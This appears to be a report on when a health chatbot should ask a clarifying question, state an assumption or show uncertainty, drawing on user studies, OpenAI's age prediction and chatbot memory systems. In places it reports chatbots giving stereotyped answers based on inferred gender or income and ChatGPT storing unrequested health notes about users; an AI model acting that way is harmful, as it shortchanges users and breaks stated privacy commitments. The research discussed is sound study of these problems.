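A badly worded question can waste the parent's time and still leave the assistant with the wrong age. Some parents asked "How old are you?" will give their own age. If 10 per cent of parents did so, the expected loss from asking would be 2 + 10*q*. At a *q* of 0.2 that is 4, no better than giving the child's dose without asking. "How old is the patient?" takes no longer to answer and avoids the problem.

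### When stating the assumption beats a question

The assistant can also answer immediately and state its assumption: "This dose is for an adult. If the patient is a child, don't use it, and tell me their age and weight." The warning takes only a moment to read, and it lets someone asking about a child correct the assumption. But a parent may see the dose and miss the warning.

Suppose the extra line of warning adds a loss of 0.5 (again an invented figure) and a share *m* of the people asking for a child miss it. The expected loss is then 0.5 + 100qm. When *q* is 0.2, this is less than the loss from asking only if fewer than 7.5 per cent of them miss the warning. That seems too much to expect of tired parents at three in the morning, so the assistant should ask. When *q* is 0.03, asking is better only if more than half of them miss it.

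Stating an assumption is best when the assumption is very likely to be right or when a mistake would do little harm. It also works well when the user would be slow to answer a question, for example over email or during a long task they have left running.

Another way to avoid asking is to answer for both cases, with the adult dose on one line and the child's doses below it. This works if there are only a few cases and each answer is short. With three unknown facts and three possibilities for each, a complete answer would have 27 versions, and the user would have to find the right one.

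*Overcoming RLHF* (2024) compares possible responses by their usefulness and the mental effort they require. Its example is a user who asks whether their outfit is appropriate for an event. A chatbot can refuse, say yes, or hedge by listing factors such as fabric and colour. It can also interrogate the user about everything from their height to their favourite colour, or clarify by asking what they are wearing and what the dress code is. The last two differ in whether the answers would change the advice. Such requests are common. In a sample of 600 real queries, more than 23 per cent were severely underspecified.

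Sometimes the system should guess. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives the example of an image generator asked for a robot relaxing under a tree. The prompt leaves out the kind of tree and the colour of the robot, but a user who dislikes the result can see what is wrong and try again. Guessing is riskier when the user may not notice a mistake, as when a parent asks about a dose for a child and gets an adult's.

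### What OpenAI's written rules say

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The Spec treats incorrect medication doses as a separate risk, an "execution error", in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, and recommends expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm. In the fever case, however, the doubt is about the patient, so asking the patient's age would help more than a caveat about the medicine.

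OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" as guidelines, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI says users and developers can override guidelines, so a clinic that wanted shorter conversations could tell its assistant to ask fewer questions. Models also may not always follow the Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a target rather than a description of how they already behave.

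Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes stronger wording. Its draft text for developers says it will often be important to ask about a user's situation before giving advice. It also warns that an AI could become annoying or push an agenda, and reports that leading models raised such considerations less than its author wanted.

None of these rules specifies how likely or how harmful a mistake must be before the assistant should ask. The clinic has to decide that itself, for example by using the expected-loss calculation.

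### Clarifying questions can make users check less

Clarifying questions take time and effort to answer, and they may also have another drawback. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the reply.

In their online experiment, 180 participants each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a dinner. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each reply, and the other half got the reply straight away. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance. For each participant, one reply met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one.

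In one scenario, participants needed a smart lock installed within a week. The chatbot might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. In the flawed reply, the chatbot followed their answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the reply with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
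|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed replies where the participant named the mistake | 38% | 30% |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in naming the mistake. The questions raised acceptance of correct replies by 15 percentage points and of flawed replies by 13. Participants became more willing to accept replies in general, but hardly any better at telling correct replies from flawed ones.

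Some of the extra acceptance was warranted, because the replies fitted people's preferences better after the questions. Participants asked for changes on grounds of taste to 11 per cent of replies, down from 19 per cent. They also felt better understood and were more satisfied. Their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so a clinic that measured only trust might not notice that people were checking less.

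The effect was strongest in the parts of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. When the mistake was in one of those parts, participants who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of the flawed replies and named the mistake in 23 per cent. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43 per cent and named the mistake in 37 per cent. In the fever case, a parent who has just told the assistant that the patient is six may feel that the dose is settled and overlook that it doesn't account for the paracetamol in a cold remedy the child has already had.

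The experiment cannot show whether the questions themselves caused this or people relaxed because the replies matched their answers. Zheng and colleagues suspect both contributed. The participants also had nothing at stake. A parent with a sick child might check more carefully, or be too tired to check at all.

If the same effect occurred at the clinic, it would matter most when the rest of the answer was unreliable. Suppose 2 per cent of replies contain some other mistake that causes a loss of 100 if the parent accepts it. Raising acceptance by 13 percentage points would add 0.02 × 0.13 × 100 = 0.26 to the expected loss from asking, which would lower the upper limit from 0.6 to about 0.55. If 20 per cent of replies contained such a mistake, asking would add 2.6 instead, bringing its expected loss to 4.6, more than that of giving the child's dose when *q* is 0.2. Zheng and colleagues suggest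 that systems run extra checks on the parts of an answer that the systems have asked about, since users are least likely to catch mistakes there.

### ChatGPT's default for users who may be under 18

OpenAI uses a safe default for a similar problem on a much larger scale. In January 2026, it began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the prediction uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

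ChatGPT applies extra protections against content such as graphic violence and sexual role play when the system predicts that a user is under 18. It also applies them when the system is unsure of the user's age or has incomplete information. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that, since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically placed these users in a version with study tools and additional parental controls. The Model Spec has had separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 since 2025, when OpenAI published *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

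People who lose the adult version because of a new prediction get an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. They can also see their age category in the account settings. Adults who want the restrictions removed must verify their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once an adult verifies their age, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account.

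Asking for an age works less well here than in the fever case, because a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to lie, while a parent who wants the right dose has good reason to answer truthfully. Typing a date of birth at sign-up is quick but unreliable. An ID check is more reliable, but it takes longer and requires the user to give up some privacy. Age prediction is meant to let most adults skip the ID check.

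#### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI gives no error rates for age prediction in its announcements or on its help page, where it says only that age prediction "is not perfect". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system was at one point misclassifying minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

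There is no published rate for the opposite mistake, classifying adults as teenagers, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version. Even a low rate would affect many people, because adults greatly outnumber teenagers on ChatGPT. Engadget put the number of teenagers using it each week at around 100 million, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* put total weekly users at over 1 billion, so about one user in ten is a teenager. If the system missed 12 per cent of the teenagers, 12 million would get the adult version and 88 million would get the teen version. If it also misclassified a hypothetical 5 per cent of the adults, about 45 million adults would get the teen version and make up about a third of its users.

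Common Sense Media, an organisation that assesses technology for families, also tested whether the system would notice teenagers who had signed up as adults. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as starting puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies.

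This was a small test of accounts used for only a week, so it can't supply an error rate, but it does raise doubts about how the default works in practice. OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it is not confident, but its announcements don't specify how confident it has to be or whether an age mentioned in a chat counts as a stated age.

#### Arguments for and against the default

The main argument for treating users of uncertain age as teenagers is that misclassifying a teenager can do more harm than misclassifying an adult. The adult loses some features and can get them back, while the teenager may see material that does lasting harm. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

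How far this argument goes depends on how unequal the harms are. If one user in ten is a teenager, and exposing a teenager is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the teen version has the lower expected loss for every account OpenAI knows nothing else about. A company would have to either accept that ratio and make new users prove they are adults, or reject it and say how much risk to teenagers it would accept for adults' convenience.

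Besides the inconvenience, restricted adults have to give up personal information to correct a mistake they didn't make. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who said they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, wants OpenAI to either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving people access. Stronger checks would protect more teenagers but require more adults to show ID.

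Even when the age category is right, the system may need to ask about the user's situation. Common Sense Media's psychiatrists judged that 201 mental health prompts all needed a crisis referral. The organisation ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch of the teen version. Before the launch, virtually all the replies contained a question, often one that checked whether the user was in immediate danger, but only 13 per cent contained a question afterwards. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between tests, so the teen version may not have been the cause. A safety question takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer could show that the user needs emergency help.

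## Choosing the form of an uncertainty marker

Once developers decide that the assistant should show its uncertainty about the patient, they have to choose an uncertainty marker, which is any word, number, colour or symbol that shows how sure the system is. The same estimate can be written as "Adult 80 per cent", "probably an adult" or "I'm not sure, but this seems to be for an adult", and people may act differently depending on which they see.

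Nearly all the experiments on markers concern doubt about an answer, such as whether a medical statement is true, rather than doubt about the person asking. People in these experiments usually couldn't tell from memory whether the answer was right, whereas users often know the facts about their own situation that the system is unsure of, such as their child's age.

### Numbers and words

A percentage is exact, but readers disagree about which percentages count as high. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) used the labels "high", "medium" and "low" instead, noting that one earlier study treated 75 per cent confidence as high and another as medium. Words have the opposite problem, because each reader has to turn them back into a rough probability.

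In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 expressions conveyed, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions as people did and gave similar, though usually somewhat higher, figures for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. Even the human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others nearly even odds. Parents would therefore be alarmed or reassured by "The patient is possibly a child" depending on how they read "possibly".

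People also don't treat opposite words as exact opposites. In the human benchmark, the average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, not 100. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 65 per cent and "unlikely" to mean 20 (invented figures), then "likely to be an adult" suggests a 65 per cent chance of an adult, while "unlikely to be a child" suggests 80 per cent. A clinic worried about overdoses should avoid the second phrase, because it makes the same estimate sound more reassuring. For the models, the two figures added up to about 96, so a model asked to compare the phrases might rate them as nearly equivalent.

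A second comparison seems to contradict the first. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions. They then fitted a separate set of values to GPT-4o, choosing those that best predicted whether its answers were correct. People rated "very likely" at 0.853 on average, but the fitted value for GPT-4o on a set of science questions was 0.355. For "almost certain", the figures were 0.92 and 0.677.

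Petridis and colleagues measured how models interpret a word, while Duan and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4o is right when it uses the word. A model can interpret "very likely" as about 85 per cent and still use it for answers that are usually wrong. The fitted values are also probably rough. The value for "likely" was exactly 0, while "confident", "positive" and "sure" all had a value of 0.839, which suggests that some words appeared too rarely for a separate estimate. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

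Developers who want the model to choose its own uncertainty phrases can test whether it uses them consistently, as Petridis and colleagues did. They gave each model a number and asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. The frontier models were generally consistent, but a few models did no better than chance. It is safer for a program to choose the phrase from a fixed list that the clinic has tested on parents. The program could also print the number beside the word, as in "probably an adult (80 per cent)", so that readers don't have to guess it.

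### Confident labels on wrong advice

Careful wording won't help if the uncertainty marker appears on reliable answers instead of unreliable ones. Fregosi and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice had a confidence label. On eight puzzles, right answers were labeled high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. On seven, these labels were reversed, and on the other five the AI expressed medium confidence.

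Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label fitted the advice and by only 2 when it did not. Low-confidence labels made people reject good advice, and the study's index of this tendency was 5.96 for correct advice labelled low-confidence and 0.53 for correct advice labelled high-confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the 20-point gain.

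In the labels that Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", high confidence appeared only on right advice and low confidence only on wrong advice. Calibration doesn't require this, and no real assistant can separate right from wrong advice so perfectly. If the clinic's assistant labelled its 80 per cent estimates "high confidence", one in five of those labels would appear on a wrong assumption even with perfect calibration. In the experiment, confident labels on wrong advice lowered accuracy. A label such as "high confidence" is therefore a poor choice when the rarer case is the dangerous one.

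### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A hedge can be in the first person or impersonal. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a September 2023 experiment with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge.

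| | No hedge | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Correct overall | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Desire to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller, non-significant effects. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy, which weakens the case for choosing first-person hedges over impersonal ones. People without the AI did slightly better than any group that had it.

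Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge. The effect of impersonal hedges was more limited to the answers that contained them. When the AI was wrong, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 33 per cent of the time without a hedge and 48 per cent with one.

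The local effect also meant that an impersonal hedge lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent. This was a loss of 11.7 points, compared with a gain of 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If people always reacted this way, hedging at random would help only when the system was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. A health assistant should be right far more often than that, so its developers would need to save hedges for doubtful cases.

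The two groups also explained the hedge differently. In the first-person group, 21 per cent attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question. In the fever case, all of these explanations would be wrong. The assistant is unsure because the parent hasn't told it something, and neither hedge makes that clear.

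Small changes of wording may matter as much as the choice of person. *Relying on the Unreliable*, another paper from 2024, measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
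| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences could be chance, but the range from 4 to 96 per cent is too wide to be chance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people still gave the same answer as the AI 73 per cent of the time after a first-person hedge, possibly because a fluent answer with links to sources followed it.

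### One score or many

When only part of an answer is wrong, a single marker doesn't show which part. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed markers make people more careful. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, had used language models before and did not work in medicine, and nearly all had degrees.

Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search Google before deciding. The researchers divided them into four groups of 48:

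- **No marker:** participants saw only the answer.
- **Whole answer:** a red bar showed one percentage, which the model had given when asked how uncertain it was.
- **Steps:** a diagram split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** red shading marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them. Participants could point at a word to see its score and could hide the shading below a chosen level.

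| | No marker | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.730* |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.820 | 0.886 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.519 | 0.573 |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.657 | 0.617 | 0.646 | 0.648 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no marker, for the overall measures.

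No uncertainty marker improved accuracy. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so it did not help people tell the two apart. Scores for each step hardly changed agreement, but they reduced the probability that a participant clicked a link from 0.557 to 0.318 and the probability of a web search from 0.342 to 0.247.

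#### Why more detail did not help

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading low-probability words red gave people "local reassurance". If only a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look safe. But a word's probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a model can say something false in very predictable words. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

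The researchers think people treated the step-by-step diagram as a check in itself and so saw less need for an outside source. Twelve people in that group did not verify the answers, compared with five who saw one score and four who saw shaded words. They also argue that seeing the reasoning raised people's confidence in the AI, but their figures conflict. The step group had slightly less confidence than the group with no marker in the main analysis (3.44 against 3.58), but more in a later exploratory analysis (3.52 against 3.24).

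They give two reasons why accuracy did not improve. Language models are often overconfident, so the scores may not have identified the wrong answers, and the questions were hard even for people who checked. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half right.

There may also have been less over-reliance to correct than in the earlier study. Without any marker, people agreed with 52 per cent of wrong answers in this experiment and 67 per cent in Kim and colleagues'. Many participants in this experiment said they already knew AI makes mistakes.

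The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences. The word scores came from the model's probabilities and appeared as shading, while the other scores came from the model's own statements and appeared as a bar or a diagram. The diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments for and against, which could make the answer look more thoroughly checked even without percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, and that a single format would have been unrealistic. The results are therefore useful to someone choosing between these three displays, but isolating the effect of detail would require showing the same kind of score in the same visual style at each level.

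### Detail that tells people what to do

More detail can help when it directs people to a particular check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds doubtful parts of a long answer and ranks them by how much they need checking. For each part, the system explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source or asking the model to clarify.

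Eighteen people used U-Lens on one answer and, on another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, participants could check only five items before passing the answer to an imaginary teammate. With the simpler labels, they used an average of 1.75 checks on items without errors, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29.

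U-Lens helped participants find what to check but did not clearly make them better at judging it. They judged the items they checked correctly 72.5 per cent of the time with U-Lens and 62.5 per cent with the labels, but the difference was not significant. They chose U-Lens's main recommended action in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not follow it blindly. Eight of the 18 found that the explanations contained too much or were repetitive, and six worried that concentrating on marked passages broke up their reading. All the participants were aged 18 to 26, and the sample was too small to show how tired parents would use such a system.

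Medically trained users don't seem to need as much detail as possible. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, showed 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnoses with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a lot. Both amounts improved participants' mental models of the system and the mental effort of using it. These improvements statistically accounted for better reliance on the system, although this kind of mediation analysis can't prove that better mental models caused it. The larger amount did not make the system seem more transparent, and Jaki and colleagues recommend a moderate amount.

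### Naming the kind of doubt

A marker can also give the reason for the doubt. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which it called "knowledge uncertainty" and "data uncertainty" to make the terms easier to understand.

In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated house prices, saw an AI's price range and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the middle of the range. Someone who moved from $200,000 to $250,000 after seeing a range centred on $300,000 would score 0.5, because they moved halfway.

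In the first experiment, each participant learned about only one kind of doubt. People relied less on the advice when the range was wider, but the name of the doubt made no significant difference. In the second experiment, one group saw only the range, while the other also saw a level for each kind of doubt, from "very low" to "very high". Average scores were similar, at 0.475 without the levels and 0.446 with them. In the group that saw the levels, average scores fell from 0.88 when both kinds of doubt were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. In an exploratory analysis, people rejected advice more often when high doubt was split by kind, although the result for knowledge uncertainty was just short of significance.

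In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Both knowledge uncertainty and uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced reliance on the AI, but the latter reduced it more. In the first experiment by Holstein and colleagues, reliance instead fell faster as knowledge uncertainty grew, though this trend was not significant. The evidence doesn't support choosing one label over the other to make people more careful.

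The labels would also be hard to use outside an experiment. Holstein and colleagues taught participants what the terms meant and excluded those who failed a test, which a clinic can't do with worried parents. A parent also couldn't tell from either label that they already have the missing information. "I don't know the patient's age" is shorter than an explanation of epistemic uncertainty and lets the parent supply the age.

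### What carries over to doubt about the patient

The findings about probability words should largely apply to statements about a patient as well as statements of fact, since a parent has to interpret "possible" or "unlikely" in both. But context can change how people read these words, so the clinic should test them in questions about children and medicines.

Shading individual words would probably work even worse for this kind of doubt. The model may assign a very high probability to every word in a correct adult dose, so none would be shaded red. The display can't mark the child's age, because it marks only words in the answer and the age isn't there.

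People checked less when they saw step-by-step scores, and this effect may carry over too. A panel with separate scores for the patient's age, weight and other medicines could look so thorough that parents don't correct it. This is more plausible because Zheng and colleagues found that people check replies less after answering clarifying questions.

The finding that markers did not improve accuracy is less likely to apply to the parent. Participants in the medical experiments had to research a difficult question, while the parent only has to notice that the assistant may have assumed the wrong age for the patient. A marker that draws attention to the age could therefore help the parent far more than the markers in the experiments helped participants.

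The three markers below use the same estimate of 80 per cent adult and 20 per cent child.

| Form | Marker | How the parent might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Patient: adult 80%, child 20%" | As 80 per cent confidence in the dose |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but this is probably for an adult" | As doubt about the medicine |
| Missing fact | "I can't see the patient's age or medical record. How old is the patient?" | As a formality, if every reply begins this way |

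The number makes the chance of a child explicit, but a parent has to work out that typing the age would help. Someone who considers 80 per cent high may decide the advice is good enough.

A parent might misread the hedge as doubt about the medicine, look up the adult dose, find that the assistant had it right and trust the answer more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with 48 per cent of wrong answers that opened with a first-person hedge. If parents of children accepted an adult dose at the same rate, and reading the hedge counted as a loss of 0.5 on the invented scale used earlier, the expected loss would be 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.48 × 100 = 10.1, compared with 2 for asking. The true rate could well be lower, because parents know the patient's age, while the participants didn't know the answers.

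In the third version, the assistant asks for the fact that would settle the doubt and corrects the parent's belief about the record, without using probability words. The U-Lens results give some reason to expect that stating a specific doubt and a next step works better than a general label, but none of these experiments tested such a message about the user. The third version also doesn't show how large the doubt is. If the assistant used it when 99.9 per cent sure that the patient was an adult, parents might stop taking it seriously, so developers should keep it for cases where asking has the lowest expected loss.

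The clinic could compare the three versions by giving parents an invented case about a sick six-year-old and counting how many enter the child's age before accepting a dose. If 50 per cent did so with one version and 65 per cent with another, the clinic would need about 170 parents per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

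## Letting users see and correct the system's picture of them

A question such as "How old is the patient?" settles only one fact. An assistant that relies on many facts about a person can show them together in a panel, where the user can find and correct mistakes. The designer has to choose which facts to include and in how much detail, and make sure that a correction changes the assistant's advice as well as the panel.

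An older precedent is tutoring software with open learner models, which researchers have built since the 1990s. These programs show students an estimate of what they know. Some let students change the estimate directly. Others make a student who disagrees answer a test question first, which is reasonable because students can be wrong about whether they understand fractions. A parent knows a child's age far better than the assistant does, so the assistant should accept a correction to it at once. But parents sometimes guess a child's weight, so the assistant could reasonably question a figure of 45 kilograms for a six-year-old.

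### TalkTuner, the first working prototype

TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype by Chen and colleagues, put a panel beside a chatbot that ran on an open Llama 2 model. The panel showed live estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Every estimate started as "unknown". To keep the panel short, it showed only the most likely value for each attribute, and users could open a menu to see the others.

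Users could also change the estimates. One arrow fixed a value at 100 per cent and another set it to 0, and the chatbot then regenerated its answer.

The estimates came from linear probes, but the arrows for changing them used a second set of probes. To estimate a user's gender, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's message and measured the activations at its end. To change the estimate, they used probes trained on the user's message, because these had more effect on the answers. In a test with 30 questions, GPT-4 correctly matched answers to gender settings 93 per cent of the time with the second set and 80 per cent with the first. A bar pinned at 100 per cent therefore records what the user asked for, and users can tell whether the change worked only from the new answer.

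Some of the effects were hard to foresee. The chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights in reply to a question about getting to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights.

#### What 19 users made of it

Chen and colleagues tried TalkTuner with 19 people, nearly all of them students or researchers. The participants asked the chatbot for help with a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a birthday party. Each person did one task with the plain chatbot, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls.

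After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. The same probes had scored at least 94 per cent on synthetic conversations, so those tests had overstated their accuracy with real users. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check that estimate.

Averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the system had little information, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. The sample had 8 men and 11 women, so chance could account for some of the gap, but Zaman and Garimella found a similar gap in a much larger sample.

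Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.0). Five said seeing the estimates was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. One participant said that if the chatbot always had such a model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

Nearly half the participants found biased answers, often by changing a value to see what would happen. One man asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days after he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers that way said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her profile.

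#### Wrong about the user, right about the answer

The man planning the Maldives trip also received suggestions for dresses, although he had never mentioned his gender. The panel listed him as female, which was wrong but explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues several times saw an estimate that was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour.

A developer who checked the probes only against users' real attributes would count these cases as failures and might remove the reading that explained the bad advice. The panel can avoid this confusion by saying "This answer assumes you are a woman," which was true for this man, instead of "You are a woman." He didn't object to stereotypes as such and would have welcomed conventional menswear, so he needed a way to correct the assumption more than he needed a chatbot that ignored gender.

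Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the panel. That link could be dangerous in the fever case. TalkTuner might show the parent's own age, gender and education correctly, and the parent might trust the dose more as a result, though none of those facts is about the patient. The study didn't test whether the panel helped people reject wrong answers.

### What ChatGPT has stored about people

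The large commercial chatbots instead let users inspect the notes that the system keeps about them between conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes from ChatGPT in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Eighty users had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it, and 65 of them had at least one note.

ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the notes without the user asking. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. Even so, few of these users can have known everything on their list.

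Psychological information appeared in 52 per cent of the notes, one of which recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But the category is broad, and nearly three-quarters of these notes recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. More worryingly, 35 per cent of participants had health information in their notes, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked.

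Dash and colleagues call the notes faithful because 84 per cent of them were "directly grounded" in what users had said. That figure measures the overlap in wording between a note and the user's whole history, which included earlier notes. When they compared each note only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47 per cent. GPT-4o also rated 77 per cent of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. For instance, a user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the note "User likes Nirvana".

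That 9 per cent comes to about three doubtful notes for each person who had any, though some may be based on uploaded files the judge couldn't see. A well-supported note can also be false if the user was mistaken.

### How memory pages work now

Dash and colleagues studied an older system in which ChatGPT kept a list of separate notes. According to the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI began moving users in June 2026 to a system that continually rewrites its memory from past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the old notes went stale, so ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after a user had come home. The new system is meant to change "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore" automatically.

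The new memory is harder to inspect. Users see a summary, which they can correct by typing or by highlighting a passage. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave things out, so a user who finds no mistakes in it can't conclude that ChatGPT has none stored. A "Sources" list can appear below an answer to show which chats, files or emails contributed to it, but this list may also be incomplete.

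The button "Don't mention this again" is also easy to misread, because it reduces future references to a fact without deleting the source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other copy, such as one in a file. Claude lists its memories by topic and lets users read, edit or delete each one, but deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories made from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Many people won't expect this. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research showing that users often misunderstand what deleting data does.

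Claude doesn't store health information by default. Users can allow it to, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what some people will want Claude to remember. The default protects privacy, but a parent who mentions a child's allergy in one conversation may wrongly assume that Claude will know about it in the next. Claude does show a notice the first time it declines to save something because of this default.

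Google's Gemini has a "Try without personalization" button that regenerates an answer without the personal context. Comparing the two versions, much as TalkTuner's users did, is the most direct way for a user to see whether personal information affected the answer. Few products offer much more than this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI memory, found that the controls companies describe publicly usually only let users edit memory or turn it off, and rarely show where a derived memory came from.

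### Which inferences people accept

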